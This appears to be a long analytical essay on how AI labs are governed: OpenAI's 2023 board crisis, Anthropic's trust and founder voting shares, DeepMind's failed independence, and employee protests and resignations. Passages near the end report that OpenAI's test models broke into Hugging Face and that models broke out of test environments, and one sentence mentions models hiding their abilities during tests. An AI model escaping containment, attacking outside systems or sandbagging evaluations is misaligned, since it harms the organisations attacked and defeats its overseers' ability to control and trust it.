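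The directors had made Murati central to their plan without securing her support for it. Toner testified that Murati had been "strikingly unsupportive" and seemed uninterested in telling her team how much her complaints about Altman had influenced the decision. Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow, Toner said, and didn't realise "that she was the wind". Murati said that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive, which is consistent with having complained about him, and that she was afraid of the company "completely blowing up".

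The directors hadn't prepared for resistance either. Sutskever had expected employees not to "feel strongly either way". He avoided the internet for most of the weekend and didn't know at first about Microsoft's plan to hire the staff. He later called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience "in board matters". Fortune (2023) reported that Toner accused the company of using an "intimidation tactic" to get her to restore Altman.

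### The Anthropic talks and the remark about destruction

Sutskever said that Toner told the other directors, on the Saturday or Sunday, about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He didn't know which side had approached the other first. The directors then held a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei, among others, who were excited but raised practical obstacles, and the proposal was soon dropped. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the proposal, but he recalled the other directors as "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all.

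Toner called this part of his testimony false. According to Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI’s Bombshell Deposition*, she wrote that she hadn't made the call happen and disagreed with his recollection that the other directors were supportive. Neither disputes that the call took place, but any account of how seriously the board considered a merger depends on the two directors' conflicting memories.

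OpenAI's lawyer used the episode to suggest a conflict of interest. She had Sutskever confirm that Holden Karnofsky, formerly of Open Philanthropy, was married to Daniela Amodei, and asked him about an article that Toner had published in October 2023. Sutskever remembered it as praising Anthropic and thought it close to "obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director. He had at one point supported removing Toner from the board. None of this shows that the directors dismissed Altman to help Anthropic, though employees who already suspected a coup would have found that easy to believe. Sutskever, who had pressed longest for the dismissal, was also the most opposed to the merger.

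At a meeting with the board, OpenAI's executives warned that the company would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner's reply became the board's most notorious remark. As Sutskever remembered it, she said that it would be consistent, and put it even more bluntly than that. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that his answer at that point was "definitely" no.

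Toner had a case in principle, because the directors owed their duty to the mission, and a nonprofit set up to make AGI safe might do more good by closing a dangerous lab than by running it. But it was a disastrous message to employees with their savings in the company. Murati told Altman that weekend that the directors "don't care if everyone quits", as long as he didn't have his hand on AGI.

Microsoft's offer also undercut the argument. If the staff had moved there, OpenAI would have collapsed and its research would have continued under Altman at an ordinary company with no nonprofit controlling it. Destroying OpenAI would therefore no longer have stopped the work the directors were worried about.

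### The outside review

Altman returned on the understanding that there would be an independent review. Taylor and Summers oversaw it and chose the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the lawyers attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust between Altman and the old board, not to worries about the safety of OpenAI's products, the speed of its work or its finances.

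This is compatible with the GPT-4 Turbo complaint, which was about whether Altman had told the truth about a safety procedure, not whether the model was dangerous. The crisis therefore tested a safety-minded board, but it was not a fight over a safety decision, since nobody was trying to stop a particular model.

WilmerHale criticised the board for acting in haste, without warning key stakeholders, investigating fully or giving Altman a chance to respond. It also concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion, and that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The last finding is only weak support for Altman, since a board may dismiss a chief executive without being obliged to. WilmerHale also found that the directors' public statement had accurately given their reasons, which counts against Altman's suspicion that they had others.

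OpenAI never published a full report, and the summary didn't explain what had caused the loss of trust, as Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024) pointed out. The summary mentioned briefings to the committee but no written report, and it gave no information about whether Altman had misled the board. *An OA update*, an online commentary from the time, relayed hearsay that the investigators had offered witnesses no confidentiality and looked only at the firing. If it's true, employees had good reason to be careful about what they told the investigators.

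The new board expressed full confidence in Altman and gave him back his board seat. It also added three directors, tightened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous hotline for whistleblowers.

### Whether a better board could have won

The directors' decision to remove Altman was defensible, though they should have checked their evidence first. They were part-time overseers who depended on him for information, so losing confidence in what he told them was a legitimate reason to replace him, even without proof that he was a liar. One explanation of why the removal failed is that the decision was wrong and the employees corrected it. The unchecked evidence supports this explanation, as does the fact that the directors' main source didn't want Altman dismissed. Sutskever also said within days that he regretted his part, but he apparently regretted the damage to the company.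 When he testified in 2026, he still thought that the way Altman behaved was no help in pursuing an ambitious aim such as building AGI safely.

The case that the directors carried out the removal badly is much stronger. They could have spoken to Kwon and Lightcap, settled on a successor who wanted the job, and, on the first day, published a few examples of the conduct they objected to. Above all, they could have found out whether Murati would defend the decision in public. The need for secrecy made some of this harder. Sutskever feared that Altman would block the attempt if he heard of it, and warning Microsoft might well have tipped him off. But two or three discreet conversations would have added little to that risk, and if Murati had refused to help, the directors would have known to wait.

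Others go a little too far in concluding that no board could have used this power, however well it prepared. They argue that the employees would still have had shares to protect and Microsoft could still have hired them. But even after a dreadful weekend, the directors won concessions when they gave in. D'Angelo kept his seat, and Altman stayed off the board for more than three months and accepted an investigation. At the worst point, Altman had also told Murati that he was "still willing to just walk away if that helps". He may not have meant it, but the result wasn't certain until the staff revolted.

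The board's poor preparation best explains why it had so few allies by Sunday night. After Microsoft's offer, the board would probably have lost anyway unless a large part of the staff had been willing to stay under a CEO other than Altman. If it had published evidence and had Murati's support, it might have persuaded some of them to stay, but nobody can say how many. The attorneys general's conditions on OpenAI's 2025 restructuring protect the nonprofit's right to replace the company's directors, but they wouldn't stop another company from offering to hire all of OpenAI's staff.

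## Anthropic's trust and DeepMind's attempts at independence

OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman but couldn't keep him from returning. Anthropic's founders, who had left OpenAI almost three years earlier, chose a different safeguard. They gave a group of outsiders who own no shares in Anthropic the power to choose most of its directors. DeepMind's founders had asked Google for an independent overseer as early as 2014 and negotiated for years without success.

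### How the Long-Term Benefit Trust works

Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 and created a class of stock, Class T, that only the trust holds. The stock earns no profits and carries no vote on ordinary shareholder business, but according to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), it lets the trust elect and remove a majority of the directors. Anthropic wanted directors to balance profit against the public good at "key junctures", when the company's decisions would affect people far beyond it.

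The trust has had the right to elect four of the seven directors since February 2026, according to the final prospectus, cited in Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). The trustees can fill three of those seats alone, but the fourth needs a further approval. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) worked out who held the seats in early October. The trust's directors were Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug maker Novartis. The trust's fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and an investors' representative, Yasmin Razavi, held the other three board seats.

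The trust has five seats. Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. They choose new trustees by majority vote, after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board. Neither the founders nor the investors vote on who becomes a trustee.

Four of the five seats were filled at the time of the listing. The chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. None of them built their reputation in AI safety. Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, was one of the first five trustees but left in 2024 for a government job.

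Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, held the fifth seat. Anthropic (2026) announced his appointment in January, and he left in August to become the company's first chief global affairs officer, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026). A trustee who might want a job from Anthropic's executives has a reason not to annoy them, though there is no sign that Cuéllar went easy on the company as a trustee. Requiring trustees to wait two years before taking a job at Anthropic would remove that reason.

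The trustees have less power than the phrase "controls the board" suggests. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the prospectus states that they have no authority over daily management or strategy. They can advise, and according to loops, they also receive advance notice of certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the shares. Unlike the safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit, they can't halt a release themselves and have to rely on the directors they chose.

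Those directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom Anthropic's conduct materially affects, and the company's stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Under Delaware law, informed directors with no personal stake in a decision can strike almost any reasonable balance, and only shareholders can sue over it. The directors may therefore delay a model at the shareholders' expense, but the public can't sue to make them do so.

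### The founders' share and their pledges

Anthropic's founders gained a separate kind of control when the company listed. In September it asked shareholders to approve a special class of stock, Class F, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. The class has a single share, which belongs to a company owned by the seven co-founders and carries 50.1% of the votes on almost everything shareholders decide, including the election of the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose.

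Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that issuing more stock can't dilute the founders' share. If no majority of the founders agrees on how to use it, its votes split the same way as the public's. While all seven are still involved, the Amodeis need the support of only two of the other five to control it. The share lapses once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

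Anthropic's seven founders own a much smaller share of the company than they control. Each has about 240 million ordinary shares. Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a charitable Public Benefit Fund, which implies a total of roughly 17 billion shares. The founders together therefore own about a tenth of the company. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic plans supervoting shares for its founders*, put Dario Amodei's stake at about 2% in August.

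Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of this equity. If Anthropic is worth $1 trillion, each stake is worth about $14 billion, and a founder who keeps the pledge will still have nearly $3 billion. The pledge should reduce the temptation to cut corners for personal wealth, but by less than 80%, because a founder who cares about the causes they plan to fund still has a reason to want the shares to be worth more. The pledges don't reduce the founders' power, because the founders could give away nearly all their ordinary shares and keep 50.1% of the vote.

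### Who can overrule the trust

Anthropic gave stockholders a way around the trust from the start. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance by lawyers who helped design the trust, calls it "a kind of modest experiment" and explains that a supermajority of stockholders could amend it, as a safeguard against the trustees. The required majority grows over time, because commitment matters more as the technology becomes more powerful.

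Critics see investors' power to override the trust as its main weakness. According to a Harvard Law paper that Fortune (2026) described in June, Anthropic's design is better than OpenAI's, but a supermajority of investors could end the trust. loops found no such power in the company's charter, under which the trust's share cannot be converted into ordinary stock without the trust's consent. The power therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published by early October.

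The founders' share has made the trust safer from outside investors, who can no longer win a general shareholder vote against the founders. But the founders are the people the trust most needs to be able to check, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, concludes that they can overrule it with only the employees' support. Employees have their own class of stock, Class E, which votes only on certain limited matters.

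### If the directors and the founders disagreed

Suppose Anthropic has trained a model that would earn billions. The trust's directors want to hold it back for six months of further testing, and the founders want to release it. The directors would first have to learn that something was wrong, and most of their information would come from executives who favoured the release. They would then need four votes out of seven to order a delay, and to dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive if he refused. The founders couldn't remove these directors, because only the trust can.

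The trust's directors have a majority of one. If one of the four sided with the founders, the founders would win 4–3. If one of the four seats was empty, the vote would be 3–3, and under the charter in force before the listing the chief executive normally breaks a tie. Amodei could therefore have settled this dispute himself for most of 2026, because one of those seats was empty. Narasimhan joined in April and Kreps resigned in May, so before October the trust's directors had outnumbered the others for only a few weeks.

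If the directors won the vote, the founders could turn to the employees. Many employees own shares, which would probably rise in value after a profitable release. In similar circumstances, OpenAI's staff took Altman's side within a weekend. Anthropic's early employees came mostly from the AI safety community and might well have sided with the directors. But the company has grown enormously since, and former employees told Nolan that it has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture. The founders could also threaten to leave and take their best researchers with them.

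Under the formal rules, then, the directors would prevail. In practice, they could probably delay a model's release briefly, because they could order the delay before anyone organised a vote to overrule the trust. To withhold a model for a year, they would need much of the staff to agree.

The founders would be in a stronger position if they were the ones who wanted to wait. They run the company, so they could order more tests, and part-time directors would struggle to prove the tests were unnecessary. The trust's directors could still dismiss Amodei, but they would then need someone to run Anthropic against its founders' wishes. Employees who had joined because of safety would find it easy to support a delay. Outside shareholders who wanted the revenue could complain, sell or sue, but they couldn't outvote the founders.

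Anthropic's structure therefore protects cautious founders better than it restrains reckless ones, so much depends on the founders remaining the cautious party. It also addresses part of Hart and Zingales's worry about amoral drift, since no bidder can take over the company by offering public shareholders a high price. Once the founders leave and their share lapses, public shareholders will elect the three remaining directors and the trust will keep its majority. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic at that point, so the choice of trustees may matter more in ten years than it does now.

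### The critics' case and Anthropic's reply

Nobody outside Anthropic has pointed to a major decision that the trust changed. The trust may still have influence, since executives may drop plans they expect the directors to reject, and outsiders would never hear of it. But there would also be no known examples if the trustees never objected to anything. Mowshowitz doubts that the trust is a safety body and thinks it looks more like one for ordinary good governance. The trustees' careers support his view. The trustees are well qualified to spot a conflict of interest or a bad foreign deal, but they would need a lot of help to judge whether a model was hiding its abilities during a test.

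Critics also complain that nothing in the prospectus binds Anthropic to caution. In Mowshowitz's reading, it mentions the risk of extinction only briefly and plays down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. It repeats Amodei's position that Anthropic won't slow down alone. The company's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, and Anthropic warns that it will lose to its rivals if this plan fails.

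A prospectus is unlikely to contain a promise of restraint, because its purpose is to warn investors about what might lose them money, and a company that breaks a promise in one can expect a lawsuit. The warnings also help Anthropic's directors by giving the company some legal room to be careful. An investor who bought shares after reading that the company must weigh humanity's interests against profit will have trouble claiming that a delay came as a surprise. But the critics are right that the prospectus doesn't require Anthropic to be careful.

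Anthropic's spokesperson told Nolan that the company wants to show that "it's possible to build AI carefully and succeed commercially", and that it remains true to its original vision. This is a fair response to accusations that the founders are acting in bad faith, but a weak one to the question of what would happen if their intentions changed or their judgment failed. The trust exists because of that risk, and Anthropic's better argument is that the trustees have no financial interest in the company and choose their own successors.

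### The pressures of the listing

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, a day after the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". The offering and a private sale to business partners together raised nearly $120 billion, of which Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion, according to Zinner. Anthropic's market value was about $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day and then fell sharply.

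The founders' votes can't protect the company from a falling share price. Anthropic pays its staff partly in shares, so a low price makes it harder to recruit and keep researchers. Employees can also now watch the value of their savings change every minute. A director who votes to delay a model will know by the end of the day roughly how much money the vote cost them.

Anthropic has also committed to spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computing. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026) reported $417 billion in future leases alone in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*. Zinner puts all its commitments at roughly $900 billion, with $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026. Anthropic orders capacity long before it expects to use it, so it would still have to pay for the chips if it slowed down.

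Anthropic could still afford a pause. By Mowshowitz's count, it had about $131 billion in hand before the listing. The new money brings that to about $248 billion, three and a half times what falls due in the first year. A lasting slowdown would be harder to afford. If Anthropic spent the whole $248 billion on its commitments, it would still owe about $650 billion, or nearly ten years of revenue at the third quarter's rate of $16.8 billion. So if a director asked for six more months of testing, the delay wouldn't bankrupt the company, but an end to its growth probably would.

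Several of the companies that Anthropic pays now own part of it. Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and an arm of the chip maker TSMC bought shares in the private sale. The shares carry no general votes, but some suppliers have other leverage, because their contracts govern when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it misses a payment. AMD's financing, for instance, becomes available as Anthropic receives and deploys AMD's chips, which rewards Anthropic for expanding. Zinner found no evidence that any supplier had used its contract to pressure the company.

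### DeepMind's ethics board

DeepMind's founders tried to make independence a condition of selling the company. When Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, it agreed to bar military use of DeepMind's technology and to have an ethics board oversee it. Facebook had reportedly offered the founders more money. Their decision to turn it down is good evidence that they cared about the conditions, though Google's computing power, which few companies could match, may also have attracted them.

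According to Hodson's history of DeepMind, Google and DeepMind signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement that would put any AGI DeepMind built under the ethics board's control. They never published the agreement or the names of the board's members, so the public could not check either. One of Hodson's anonymous sources thought the agreement gave DeepMind solid legal backing, and another said that all three founders sat on the board. If both sources were right, the founders had secured a large say for themselves over any AGI the company built.

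Musk hosted a meeting of the board at SpaceX in 2015, and it seems to have been the only one. His chief of staff at the time later told the biographer Walter Isaacson that Musk left convinced that Google had no intention of limiting its own power. Musk had a motive to think so, since he was about to found a competitor, and Hassabis came to feel betrayed by him. People who knew enough about AI to oversee DeepMind tended to have their own plans for the technology.

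The founders then tried to change DeepMind's legal structure. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2021 that they had discussed greater autonomy with staff as early as 2015 and negotiated with Google for years. They reasoned that no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. They considered a legal form that nonprofits use, and at one point they proposed a partial spin-off. They hired an outside lawyer, and staff drafted rules to keep DeepMind's AI out of autonomous weapons and surveillance.

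In April 2021 Hassabis told staff that the talks were over. People familiar with the plans told the newspaper that the structure made no financial sense for Alphabet, which had invested heavily in DeepMind and was willing to keep funding it. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and Alphabet wrote off £1.1 billion that the lab owed it. A lab that needs that much help every year can't credibly threaten to leave. The founders had the most bargaining power in the weeks before they signed the sale, when Google still needed their consent, and they used it to get a board that Google could ignore.

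DeepMind had already seen how easily a parent company can end independent oversight. Its health division had a panel of outside reviewers with a budget and the freedom to publish criticism, and the panel did publish some. The panel ended after Google decided in 2018 to absorb the division.

### Who decides on safety at Google DeepMind

When the talks ended, Hassabis said that a board of mostly senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work. Google merged the lab with its other main AI research group in 2023 and put Hassabis in charge of both. The company says that two internal councils, both made up of employees, have since handled safety: one under senior executives, which reviews projects and releases, and one under Shane Legg, which concentrates on extreme risks from AGI.

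Hassabis probably has more influence over AI at Google than he would have had running a semi-independent laboratory. But he is also responsible for Google's commercial models, and he reports to Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, who answers to the board. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half of Alphabet's votes, so they can replace the board and could still overrule everyone at DeepMind.

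The condition about military use has fared no better than the ethics board. In February 2025 Google revised its AI principles and dropped a pledge not to develop AI for weapons. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement, so either his views had changed since 2014 or he no longer thought the condition was worth defending.

### What an independent overseer needs

Anthropic's trust can use its votes to appoint and remove directors even if the executives object. DeepMind's ethics board was backed only by a contract. If Google had broken that contract, DeepMind would have had to sue its own parent company with Google's money.

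The trust needs money to pay for advice that doesn't come from Anthropic's management, though not the billions it would need to run a laboratory. The Public Benefit Fund, which has 5% of the company, is separate from the trust, so the trustees have no comparable wealth to draw on. The OpenAI Foundation has nearly a quarter of OpenAI and could quickly hire dozens of technical experts if its directors wanted them.

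Without such experts, the trustees depend on what Anthropic tells them. OpenAI's old board had the votes to dismiss its chief executive, but it still learned about ChatGPT from Twitter. Anthropic's trustees at least have a right to notice before some important transactions, but knowing that a model is about to be transferred doesn't help them decide whether it is dangerous. The outside evaluators Amodei has agreed to admit could help a good deal, provided they can speak to the trustees without going through management.

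DeepMind's founders wanted to restrain Google but lacked the power to do it. Anthropic's trustees have the power, but nobody knows whether they would use it against founders they admire, on a technical question, while a trillion-dollar company's share price was falling. They are better placed than OpenAI's directors were in one respect, because they would not have to run the company themselves. One of them, Bernanke, has also made unpopular decisions during a financial panic. The trustees could most easily show that they take the job seriously by keeping all four of their seats on Anthropic's board filled, because a single vacancy can let the chief executive decide.

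## What employees have changed by joining, protesting and leaving

In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired the company's chief executive, and staff got him reinstated within days by threatening to leave. Employees at several labs have since tried to use the same power to improve safety, and have found it much harder.

### Where staff get their power, and what weakens it

Few people know how to train a frontier model, and the labs bid against one another for them. A researcher who resigns can soon be working for a competitor, as Anthropic's founders were after they left OpenAI as a group. Employees also see things that outsiders can't, such as how an unreleased model behaves when it seems to detect a test.

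Dario Amodei tries to use recruits to pressure his competitors. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. He has an interest in believing this, since it implies that Anthropic's success is good for everyone's safety. But the effect is plausible for practices that candidates can see from outside and that burden a company less than losing the candidates would. The prospect of losing recruits is unlikely to make a lab delay its best model by a year.

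Equity weakens employees' power because their savings grow with the company's value, and they may forfeit shares if they leave early. Confidentiality terms limit what they can reveal, so someone who resigns over a danger may be unable to prove that it exists. The lab can also replace them with someone less worried. The economist Albert Hirschman pointed out in 1970 that when an organisation declines, it often loses its best critics first, because the people who care most about its quality are the first to leave. OpenAI lost roughly half of its safety researchers in 2024, so its managers probably heard fewer objections afterwards.

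### OpenAI's safety team and the missing chips

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, which had four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever led it with Jan Leike, another alignment researcher. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over the four years. Because the company was buying chips quickly, the team's share of the total would shrink, falling to 10% once capacity had doubled.

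About half a dozen people told Fortune in May 2024 that the team never got close to 20% and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Sutskever and Leike resigned that month, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike, who joined Anthropic, accused OpenAI of letting safety "take a back seat to shiny products" (Nolan, 2025, *New 'OpenAI Files' report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*).

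The resignations made the problem public but didn't get the safety team the computing power OpenAI had promised. It had made that promise in a blog post, so nobody could enforce it. OpenAI also needed the chips to train and run its products.

### The exit agreements

The same month, staff won their clearest victory, over the agreements OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign. These barred them from ever criticising the company or revealing that the agreement existed, and those who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned in April 2024, refused even though he expected this to cost him about 85% of his family's wealth.

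The news site Vox published the terms on 17 May. Altman wrote the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he hadn't known about the clause, and that he was embarrassed. Vox then published incorporation papers, signed by Altman, that gave the company power over former employees' shares. He may have signed them without reading them closely, but that is a poor excuse for a clause that could have wiped out his employees' savings. Within a week OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their shares and released most of them from the ban on criticism.

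OpenAI probably backed down so quickly because the clause threatened every employee who owned shares, including those with no interest in AI safety. The clause would also have made hiring harder, and the company lost almost nothing by dropping it. That July, Anthropic also admitted that some of its past severance agreements had banned criticism, and said it would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

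### The right to warn

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, and six withheld their names. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because the laws mostly protected people who reported crimes, and much of what worried them was legal.

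The signatories asked AI companies to accept four principles:

- **Criticism:** companies would not ban employees from criticising them over risks, or punish critics by taking their equity.
- **Anonymous reports:** employees could raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body without giving their names.
- **Open discussion:** current and former employees could discuss risks publicly as long as they protected trade secrets.
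- **Last resort:** companies would not retaliate against someone who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

The last principle was the hardest for a company to accept, because the employee would decide when the other channels had failed. A company could reasonably fear that someone who had lost an argument about a product would call the product a safety risk. But without something like this principle, the company controls whether anyone outside hears of a danger.

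California granted part of the request in SB 53, a law that took effect in January 2026. It forbids AI developers from punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or to a manager who can act on it. The largest developers must also let those employees report anonymously inside the company. The law covers only people whose job is to assess or manage serious safety risks, so it would probably not cover a researcher who trains models and notices a danger by chance. It also doesn't protect anyone who goes to the press.

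The letter's effect is less certain than that of the revolt over equity. It may have helped persuade legislators, but they passed the law more than a year later, after many other people had asked for one.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its test models had broken into Hugging Face, employees of several labs published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to back an international project to create the technology and institutions that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", meaning recursive self-improvement. They said competitive pressure was too strong for any company or country to slow this development alone.

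The statement had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), and eventually 1,171. The signatories included Amodei; Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; and Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta's AI division. Of the first twenty people on the published list, eight worked at Anthropic, four at Google, three at Meta, three at OpenAI, one at the OpenAI Foundation, one at Thinking Machines, a smaller lab, and none at xAI. The list begins with prominent people, so these figures are a poor guide to where the other 1,151 worked.

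The statement was easy for companies to support because its signatories did not ask anyone to slow down immediately or commit any employer to doing so later. ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) quotes approving replies from OpenAI and Anthropic, while Meta declined to comment. An employee takes little risk by signing a letter that her chief executive has signed or endorsed, so a signature is weak evidence of what she would give up for safety.

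John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist of Thinking Machines, gave a better reason for signing. He thought the statement would help establish "common knowledge" that labs might need to coordinate. A researcher who privately favours a slowdown may keep quiet because she assumes her counterparts at other labs would carry on. Once they have all signed the same public statement, each knows the others are willing to discuss a slowdown. Schulman also wanted the labs to start working out, before the government got involved, how they could slow down. The statement did not ask them to do this.

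The US government has not set up the effort that the signatories asked for. The closest thing to it is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the one-page document calls for four layers of checks on the companies, including outside evaluators and an independent board to oversee safety. President Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". The accord mentions future laws only vaguely. Amodei notes that the White House also took steps that month to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could become part of an international system, but it gives no one a way to slow a competitor down.

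Basu describes the accord as Washington's response to that summer's safety failures, so the employees can't claim much credit for it. They may have done more to shape the debate among the labs. In September Amodei borrowed the statement's title for his own plan. But he had also signed the statement, and outsiders can't tell whether he was following his staff or leading them.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

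Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, reached far more people than the 1,171 signatories did. He worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. On 8 September 2026 he resigned from Anthropic in a post on X, writing that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". The post had over 115 million views by the next day.

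The researcher's accusation was more limited than the headlines suggested. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, but did not call it fake. He also said that private companies should not be deciding alone whether to develop such systems. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but feared that it would. His post is therefore a well-informed forecast and doesn't show that Anthropic had broken any rule.

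According to *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026), he left Anthropic after four months; his first shares would have vested two months later, around the time of the company's stock listing. He still owned shares in OpenAI, which might benefit from criticism of Anthropic, but he criticised both companies and said he was leaving the industry. Criticising OpenAI could have put those shares at risk under the terms it abandoned in 2024, so the earlier protest may have made it easier for him to speak.

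Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon the next day but stayed in his job. His personal estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade was more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was "trying its best", but said it had no plan yet for making a superintelligence safe and was not clearly on track to find one. Hubinger has no obvious commercial reason to say this about his employer.

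Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published his call for a slower pace and promised to let outside evaluators work permanently inside Anthropic. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) describes the company as at the centre of a "media storm" that week. Anthropic had probably been considering the policy before Coxon left, since a company would need more than four days to prepare for evaluators with that much access. Amodei also gave two other reasons for the decision: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Coxon may still have hastened the announcement or made it harder to weaken.

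The accidents had a quicker and clearer effect. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some evaluations that summer after their models broke out of test environments, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

### Fears about unreleased models

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that by November many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates described systems far more capable than the public ones and very hard to contain even during tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models*, mentions that another option under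 discussion was to sell narrower products and give outsiders only limited access.

Two dozen is a large number of sources for a news story but a tiny fraction of the two workforces. The sources were also anonymous, and worried employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter. The report is good evidence that a serious argument was going on inside both companies, but much weaker evidence of what most employees thought.

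OpenAI told Mills that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe, and that Anthropic might slow down or hold models back. Anthropic is right about internal models, since OpenAI had not released the agents that attacked Hugging Face. A lab that didn't release its best model would still have a dangerous system, and might use it to build a more capable one. But neither company promised to stop training any model. As of early December, employees had informed the public by voicing their fears, but had not visibly changed any decision.

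Warnings that stay inside a company can also fail, since employees who know about a danger early may have no way to make their managers act. According to Basu, The New York Times reported on 29 September that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety concerns months before the company's models started breaking into other organisations' computers.

### Whether to work inside a lab

A researcher worried about AI adds little to the danger by joining a lab if someone less careful would otherwise have the job. But the same reasoning reduces the good she can claim. If the lab could have hired someone 95% as productive, she speeds it up by only 5% of one person's work, and if she does the same safety work her replacement would have done, she adds only 5% of one person's work to safety too. To do more good than that, she must do something her replacement wouldn't, such as refusing to approve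 a bad test or telling the board about it.

Their jobs make it easy to see why Hubinger stayed and Coxon left, even though they agreed about the danger. Hubinger's team studies how to make models safe, and a less worried person in his place might do that work worse or not at all. Coxon worked on pretraining, which makes models more capable whatever the researcher believes. The distinction isn't perfect, because safety research that makes a model more reliable also makes it easier to sell.

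Critics add that worried employees make a lab look more respectable by working there. Most of Anthropic's early staff came from the AI safety community, so customers and politicians could easily mistake the company's views for the community's. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that Anthropic is "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". The criticism is fair when applied to employees who keep quiet, but it applies less to Hubinger, who used his position to tell the public that his company had no plan. Coxon's warning also carried weight largely because he had worked at two labs, and he could not have given it if he had never joined one.

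The public record probably understates what insiders achieve. Mira Murati made sure that GPT-4 Turbo went through OpenAI's safety review, for example, but outsiders learned of it only through a lawsuit years later. It is unclear how many similar cases there are. The known ones suggest that employees succeed when they ask for something the company can easily grant, such as a review that its policy already requires or the removal of an abusive clause. Employees have not yet made a lab give up a large share of its chips or stop training a model.

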